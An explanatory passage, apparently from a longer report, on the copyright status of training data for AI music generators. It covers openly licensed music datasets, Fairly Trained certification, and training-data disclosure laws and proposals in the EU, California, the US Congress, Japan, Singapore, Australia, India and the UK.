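Stamatiadis and colleagues describe the Internet Archive Music Dataset, with 34,800 hours of audio, as the largest public collection of captioned music. They searched the Archive for audio whose uploader had linked to a Creative Commons licence or used the words "creative commons" in the description. They then removed BY-NC-ND items and duplicates, and used a language model to filter out podcasts and other speech. They also excluded files of ten minutes or more, which they admit may leave too little jazz and classical music.

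The Archive can contain mislabelled music because anyone with an account can upload a recording and declare a licence. A fan might upload a bootleg concert and tick a Creative Commons box without owning any rights in it. A band might license its recording of a cover without having the right to license the song.

The search could also match a recording whose description mentions Creative Commons only in reference to the cover art. The no-derivatives filter checks licence links, so it could miss an item whose uploader wrote "Creative Commons BY-NC-ND" in the description without linking to the licence.

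To catch some of these errors, Stamatiadis and colleagues used a program to look up artist and file names in MusicBrainz, an open music database. Suppose someone uploaded "Salt Road" by the invented singer Mirela Voss. If MusicBrainz had a registered composition code for the song, the program would flag it as "very likely copyrighted". If MusicBrainz had codes only for Voss's other songs, the program would mark the file as possibly not under a Creative Commons licence. If the program found no reliable match, it would keep the uploader's label.

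The label "very likely copyrighted" means that the uploader may not have had the right to license the song. The wording is confusing because music under a Creative Commons licence is normally copyrighted too. The label could also be wrong, since a songwriter can register a composition and still release it under an open licence.

The check probably works best for established songwriters, who are more likely to appear in MusicBrainz with registered works. It could easily miss a bootleg by an obscure musician or a file named "track03". Comparing the sound would catch some of these. Stability AI used Audible Magic, the company that matched recordings in the Suno case, to check the music for Stable Audio Open, a model trained on openly licensed audio. But audio matching finds only recordings that are in the database.

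A false licence label gives a developer no permission, because uploaders can't license rights they don't have. In the United States, an honest mistake may reduce the damages but isn't a defence to infringement. Stamatiadis and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong and leave users responsible for following the law.

JamendoMaxCaps contains about 14,500 hours of instrumental music from Jamendo, where musicians publish their own work. False licences are probably less common there than on the Internet Archive, though a musician can still upload a cover or use someone else's sample. Some Jamendo licences forbid commercial use. Because the music is all instrumental, a model can't learn from it how to produce a song with vocals.

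The Song Describer Dataset contains about 1,100 human-written descriptions of 706 openly licensed recordings. It is useful mainly for testing, because it is far too small to train a general music generator. A developer can give a model one of the descriptions and compare the result with the real recording.

The Internet Archive dataset is much larger than the 2,500 hours reported for Moûsai, so open music could probably have supplied that project. But the dataset is only about a ninth as long as the collections in Suno's leaked code. Combining it with JamendoMaxCaps would give about 49,000 hours if the two didn't overlap, close to the 50,000 to 100,000 hours that Schneider and colleagues suggested for future work. A commercial developer would have less music to use because it would have to remove the non-commercial tracks and would probably want to remove the flagged files.

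### Whether permission costs quality

Suno calls version 6 its best model yet, though its training data lacks Universal and Sony recordings. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that much of what improves these models is "not the data", and credited research and tuning to users' preferences. Suno is praising its own product, but these statements make it harder for the company to argue that it needed nearly every recording on the internet. The labels could reply that version 6 is good because it learned from models trained on their music.

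An older comparison also suggests that licensed music can be enough. In *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), Meta's researchers asked people to rate songs from MusicGen and Google's MusicLM. The largest version of MusicGen scored about 85 out of 100 for overall quality and MusicLM about 81, and the two scored nearly the same for following prompts. MusicGen had trained on less than a tenth as many hours of music as MusicLM. However, the models also differed in design, and Meta was testing its own model against a competitor's.

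Training only on openly licensed music may noticeably limit what a generator can produce. Stability AI trained Stable Audio Open on about 7,300 hours of audio, much of it sound effects, and warned that the model couldn't produce realistic vocals. The cause could be the small amount of singing in the data, the model's design, or both.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training music. Stamatiadis and colleagues point out that without large open datasets, researchers struggle to tell whether a model improved because of its design or its data. A fairer test would be to train the same model twice, on 30,000 hours each of openly licensed and scraped music, then ask listeners to compare the results without knowing which was which. A second test could use ten times as much music for the scraped version, since scraping's main advantage is its larger supply.

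### Certification by Fairly Trained

Listeners can't tell by ear whether a developer had permission to use its training music. The non-profit Fairly Trained began certifying models in January 2024 to give customers some assurance. Its founder, Ed Newton-Rex, had led Stability AI's audio team and resigned because the company argued that unlicensed training was fair use. Most of the first companies Fairly Trained certified, including Rightsify, made music.

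To qualify for Fairly Trained certification, a developer has to show that it owns the training material, has a licence for it, or took it from the public domain or under a suitable open licence. The organisation doesn't accept fair use as a substitute for permission. It also expects developers to check the rights in their data and keep records of what they used.

Certification relies mainly on the developer's written submission. Fairly Trained can ask questions and withdraw a certificate if it learns that the information was wrong, but this is a much weaker check than the one the labels' experts made when they spent two weeks fingerprinting Suno's files. A developer could leave a dataset off its list, or rely in good faith on a supplier that didn't own everything it sold. Audio matching by an independent company would make the certificate more convincing, at least for well-known recordings.

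A certificate also doesn't show that the musicians on a recording agreed to its use. And a licensed music generator may still rely on other models trained on unlicensed material. MusicGen and Stable Audio Open, for example, both use T5 to process prompts, and Google trained T5 on text scraped from the web.

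## What lawmakers require and propose

Fairly Trained can check only the developers that apply for a certificate. Lawmakers can compel the others to disclose what they trained on. The European Union and California have passed laws that require disclosure, though neither law requires a list of songs. Elsewhere, governments have mostly debated whether developers need permission to copy recordings. Japan and Singapore allow a lot of copying for AI training, Australia has refused to add a copyright exception for it, and India has proposed letting developers copy in return for a compulsory payment.

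### The EU AI Act's training summaries

Article 53 of the AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs from text and data mining, and to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Both duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

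Companies prepare the summary using the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). They describe their data by type, such as licensed data, scraped websites or user data, and give its size as a range. Audio has three ranges: under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million hours, and over 1 million hours. MusicLM's 280,000 hours and the 381,813 hours in Suno's leaked code would both fall in the middle range.

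Companies that scraped websites must also list the domain names that supplied the most data, as Pinsent Masons explains. The template sets the cut-off at the top 10 percent. This makes sense for a text model trained on millions of websites, but a music developer may use very few. The leaked Suno code lists nine sources, so 10 percent would be less than one source. A developer in that position might list YouTube, which apparently supplied about 70 percent of the hours, and leave out Deezer and Genius.

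If a summary listed "audio from YouTube", Mirela Voss, the invented singer of "Salt Road", would learn that the developer used a site where the song is available, but not whether it took the song. In the template, the company also describes how its crawler behaves, for example at paywalls and CAPTCHAs. A full description might reveal stream ripping, though a company that doesn't regard YouTube's cipher as a barrier could omit the ripping in good faith.

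Rights holders wanted a list of works, but developers objected that detailed lists would give away trade secrets and that they often don't know who owns a file. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers settled for a summary that is broad in scope without much technical detail. The ownership objection is weaker for music than for web pages because audio fingerprints can identify many recordings, as they did in the Suno case.

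Developers that sign the copyright chapter of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 promise not to circumvent effective technological measures when they crawl the web. German courts have treated YouTube's cipher as such a measure, so a signatory that used YT-DLP would probably be breaking its promise. Following the code doesn't protect a company from a copyright suit, since the AI Act doesn't change how copyright is enforced.

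### Whether a music generator is a general-purpose model

Article 53 applies only to models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. Music isn't on the list, but the Commission says the rule isn't absolute.

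The size of a model can be checked roughly. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

$C \approx 6ND$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes. At MusicLM's rate of 600 tokens a second, the audio in Suno's leaked code comes to about 825 billion tokens. A model with a billion weights would need about 5 × 10²¹ operations to go through it once, a twentieth of the threshold. But Suno now reports having more than 100 million audio files. If they average three minutes and 24 seconds, like the leaked YouTube clips, they contain about 12 trillion tokens, and a model with 1.5 billion weights would pass the threshold the first time through. Suno's models may work quite differently from MusicLM, so this shows only that a commercial music generator could be large enough.

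The range of tasks is the harder condition. Suno's songs include sung lyrics, so a lawyer could argue that its models generate language as audio. But PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the Commission's guidance excludes models trained for a single task, such as turning text into speech, even if they use as much computing power as a general-purpose model. Singing lyrics over a backing track is a broader task than reading them aloud, but much narrower than what a chatbot does.

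A generator that makes only music therefore probably falls outside Article 53, whatever its size. If so, the summaries that Advocate General Szpunar pointed copyright owners to won't help musicians much, because the companies that use the most music may not have to publish them.

### California's AB 2013 and Suno's disclosure

California's law has no such gap. AB 2013 covers almost any generative AI system released since 2022 that Californians can use, so it applies to Suno and Udio. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The text of the law, which the legal information site FindLaw reproduces, lists twelve items, including:

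- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which may be a general range
- whether the data includes anything protected by copyright
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- when the developer collected it

Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* lists its training data sources as user content, records of user activity, "certain other licensed content" and, for some features, instrument samples. It puts the music at more than 100 million audio files and says some data may be subject to intellectual property protection. It doesn't mention YouTube, despite Suno's admission in court.

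The omission may have an innocent explanation, since the page may describe only the models that replaced the older ones. But the wording seems to have changed. In July, a Suno spokesperson said the company's "public filings and disclosures" described training on publicly available music from third-party websites, according to Music Business Worldwide. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)*, which covers its speech models, still includes a similar description. AB 2013 doesn't require companies to keep old versions online, so a musician whose song helped train a retired model may find nothing about it.

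Suno's page gives more detail about version 6, which the labels allege Suno trained on songs from its older models. Suno states that it trains on user content, uses synthetic data, and has a volume of available data "consistent with the number of outputs" people have generated. This suggests that Suno's own models made many of the 100 million files, which would favour the labels' account over one in which version 6 learned only from ratings. But the wording is vague, and Suno doesn't give separate figures for licensed and generated music.

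On its speech page, Suno names its source only as "third-party websites on the open internet", and it may think AB 2013 requires no more than that. If that satisfies the law, a developer that trains on audio from YouTube doesn't have to mention YouTube. California could argue that a category of websites isn't a source, but AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, by Popular AI (2026), says that the state would probably have to enforce the act through its unfair competition law.

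xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block even this limited duty, arguing that the law was too vague, forced the company to speak and took its trade secrets without compensation. California answers that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which the state has more freedom to require than other speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports.

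The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair, but xAI's complaint about trade secrets is hard to reconcile with disclosures as vague as Suno's. California defends the law mainly as a way to help consumers compare products. A summary could serve that purpose even if no musician could learn from it whether a developer used a particular song.

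### US bills that would identify individual works

The *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act, would let Voss ask about "Salt Road" directly. Senators from both parties introduced the bill in July 2025, and two members of the House of Representatives introduced a version there in January 2026. Neither chamber has passed it. It would work like this:

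1. Voss swears that they believe in good faith that a developer trained on their work, and that they will use the answer only to protect their rights.
2. The clerk of a federal court checks the paperwork and issues a subpoena. No judge has to assess whether Voss's belief is reasonable.
3. The developer must hand over copies of Voss's works from its training data, or records that identify them with certainty.
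4. If the developer doesn't comply, a court will presume that it copied the work unless it proves otherwise.

The presumption covers copying, not infringement, so the developer could still claim fair use. Voss could ask only about their own works and couldn't share the records without "proper authorization or consent". That could make it hard for independent musicians to compare results before deciding whether to sue together. But copyright owners can authorise someone to act for them, so a collecting society might be able to request records for thousands of songwriters.

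The bill doesn't require developers to keep records or disclose how they got a song, and it doesn't explain how they should find "Salt Road" among millions of files if the title is missing. A copy of the file might help show where the song came from, since its format and compression could suggest YouTube, but the developer may be able to provide a record instead. The bill defines training material to include "annotations describing the material", which might let a musician such as Jason Isbell argue for access to the captions too.

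Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that performers' and authors' groups, including the Recording Academy and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, support the TRAIN Act. Developers can object that allowing subpoenas based only on a sincere belief invites huge numbers of requests. The bill allows sanctions for bad-faith requests, but these wouldn't reduce the workload much because most musicians would be sincere. An automated fingerprint search would make the requests much less work to answer.

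California's AB 412, still only a proposal in April 2026, would let copyright owners send a developer a fingerprint of a work and ask whether the work was in its training data. Fingerprints would suit music collected from YouTube, where titles are often wrong.

Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced the CLEAR Act on 10 February 2026, according to the Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), a group that favours strong intellectual property rights. The bill would require developers to notify the U.S. Copyright Office about the copyrighted works they trained on, whether or not an owner asks.

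If a developer had taken "Salt Road" from YouTube, the rules would have these effects:

| Rule | Status | What the developer would reveal | Could Voss confirm the use of "Salt Road"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but probably doesn't cover music-only models | YouTube as a main source | No |
| California AB 2013 | In force, under challenge | A general description of sources, perhaps without YouTube | No |
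| TRAIN Act | Introduced in both chambers | Voss's own works in the training data | Yes, if the developer can identify the file |
| CLEAR Act | Introduced in the Senate | A notice about the copyrighted works used | Perhaps, depending on how detailed the notice is |

### Exceptions in Japan and Singapore

Disclosure helps Voss only if Voss has a right to enforce. Japan has gone furthest in limiting such rights. Since January 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone use a work, commercially or not, for purposes other than enjoying what the work expresses. The statute lists data analysis as one such purpose. The article covers sound recordings as well as compositions, and owners can't opt out.

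The exception doesn't apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner or if one of the developer's aims is to reproduce the expression in the works. Training a general model on ten million songs would normally qualify, but training a model on forty songs by Mirela Voss so that it generates Voss's melodies probably wouldn't.

Japan's Article 30-4 doesn't require lawful access, so it is more permissive than the European exceptions. In 2024 guidance, the Agency for Cultural Affairs advised developers to avoid websites they know host pirated material, and warned that using such sites could make them more likely to be liable for infringing outputs. But it didn't say that an unlawful source automatically rules out the exception. Japanese law also treats bypassing an access control as infringement unless it causes the owner's interests no unreasonable harm, which is a separate problem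 for stream ripping. A company that used YT-DLP in Tokyo would have a good defence for the training but a less certain one for the download.

Singapore's exception, section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021, also covers commercial use. Its definition of "computational data analysis" includes using a work as an example to improve a computer program, which describes machine learning well. Unlike Japan, Singapore requires lawful access, and the statute's examples rule out access gained by circumventing a paywall. A developer also can't normally use a source it knows to be infringing, such as the pirated copy of Spotify's catalogue.

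YouTube is harder to classify under section 244. Under the statute, a person who breaks a database's terms of use lacks lawful access, so anyone who downloads in breach of YouTube's terms seems to lack it. But the statute also voids contract terms that restrict permitted data analysis. A developer could argue that this voids YouTube's ban on downloading, at least for training. The cipher would then matter more than the contract, as it does in Europe.

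Developers like these exceptions because they can train without negotiating with millions of owners or waiting years for a court to rule on fair use. Musicians lose the right to refuse and the ability to charge. JASRAC, Japan's main collecting society for songwriters, has objected to Article 30-4 on these grounds. The objection is stronger for music now that labels sell training licences, because a court could count lost licence fees as unreasonable harm. If it did, Japan's exception would be much narrower for music generators than it appears.

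### Australia's refusal and India's compulsory licence

In October 2025, Australia's government ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception to copyright. Technology companies had asked for one, and the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, had raised the idea in August. Supporters argued that without an exception, developers would train their models in other countries. The government sided with musicians and other creators, who argued that an exception would let companies take their work without paying. It asked an expert group to consider licensing instead, including a possible collective scheme.

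Australia's refusal to create an exception leaves its existing law in place. The country has no general fair use defence, so a company that saves recordings there to train a commercial generator normally needs a licence, whether or not it bypasses a cipher to get them. But supporters of an exception were right that developers can go elsewhere. If Suno copied an Australian singer's songs in the United States, Australia's refusal doesn't make those copies unlawful.

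In December 2025, a committee convened by India's industry department recommended a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could use any work they had accessed lawfully, and owners couldn't refuse. Developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it through collecting societies and similar organisations. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented and asked for an exception for text and data mining that owners could opt out of.

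The royalty rate would matter a great deal. Suno has more than 2 million subscribers, and its cheaper plan costs $8 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide. If 2 million subscribers paid that price, Suno would take in $192 million a year. A hypothetical 2 percent royalty would raise $3.84 million. Divided equally among 20 million recordings, each would receive about 19 cents a year, which the song's writers and the recording's owner would presumably have to share.

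A compulsory licence would spare small developers from negotiating, and musicians without a lawyer would get at least some payment. But Universal would lose the power to reject a deal or insist on conditions, such as Udio's ban on downloads. The licence wouldn't automatically cover stream ripping, because developers would need lawful access to the recordings. If India interpreted that condition the way the Munich court interpreted European law, a developer would have to get files from somewhere other than YouTube before it could use the licence. The licence would then be of little use to the developer if nobody had to supply the audio.

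### The United Kingdom and the European Parliament

The British government has considered most of these ideas without choosing one. Its consultation, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, set out four options:

- leave the law as it is
- require a licence in all cases
- allow mining without an opt-out
- allow mining with an opt-out, along with transparency rules

The government originally preferred the last option, which resembled EU law. Musicians and other creators campaigned hard against it. Among respondents using the government's online form, 88 percent wanted a licence required in all cases and only 3 percent supported the government's choice. These figures measure how well each side mobilised more than they measure public opinion, but they made the plan difficult to defend.

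While the government was deciding, members of the House of Lords tried to force AI companies to disclose their training data. They settled for a requirement in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that ministers publish a report and an economic assessment within nine months. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 18 March, just inside the deadline. *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the number of consultation responses at 11,520.

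The UK government no longer has a preferred option on copyright and AI. It has "essentially binned" all of them and will watch the courts, the economy and other countries, according to *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026). Waiting is defensible while the cases are unresolved. It also favours whichever side would do worse under new legislation, though nobody yet knows which side that is.

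For now, British law allows text and data mining without permission only for non-commercial research by people with lawful access to the work. A company that rips songs in London to train a commercial generator can't use that exception. If it rips them in Boston instead and offers the finished model in London, it may avoid British copyright law, depending on what the Court of Appeal decides in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*.

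The European Parliament wants to close that route in the EU. In March 2026, it adopted a resolution calling for EU copyright law to apply to every generative model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. It also asked for itemised lists of the works used, and for a presumption that a developer used a work if the developer doesn't meet its transparency duties. Such rules would apply to Suno even if Article 53 doesn't, and would give Voss a realistic way to find "Salt Road". But the resolution isn't binding, and only the European Commission can propose the legislation Parliament wants.

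Developers can fairly object that if every country applied its own copyright law to training done elsewhere, a company would have to satisfy the strictest of those laws. Rights holders can answer that companies already have to meet local safety rules for imported products. The comparison is imperfect, because a toy with lead paint is dangerous wherever it is sold, while a model trained lawfully in Japan may not contain a copy of anyone's song.

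### The US administration and Congress

The Trump administration has sided with developers on whether training infringes copyright. Giella reports that the White House said in its March 2026 legislative framework that it believes training on copyrighted material doesn't violate copyright law. It acknowledged that others disagree and asked Congress to leave the matter to the courts. In September, the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI and urged the court to reject "any argument" that training language models on copyrighted texts is unlawful.

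Suno can cite both documents, but neither binds Judge Saylor, and the brief concerned text. The U.S. Copyright Office has taken a much less favourable view of music generators. The administration's position on training also wouldn't excuse Suno if the company bypassed an access control.

The framework suggests that Congress let copyright owners negotiate with AI companies as a group "without incurring antitrust liability". This could help musicians, especially independent ones, because competing musicians who agree on a price together can otherwise risk a price-fixing claim. But participation would be voluntary, so a developer that expected to win on fair use would have little reason to join.

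Giella lists two bills and a discussion draft in Congress that would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material. These proposals conflict with the White House's request that Congress leave fair use alone. The TRAIN Act fits that request better because it would help copyright owners discover copying without deciding whether the copying was lawful.

Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Meanwhile, the labels' case against Suno continues under existing law.
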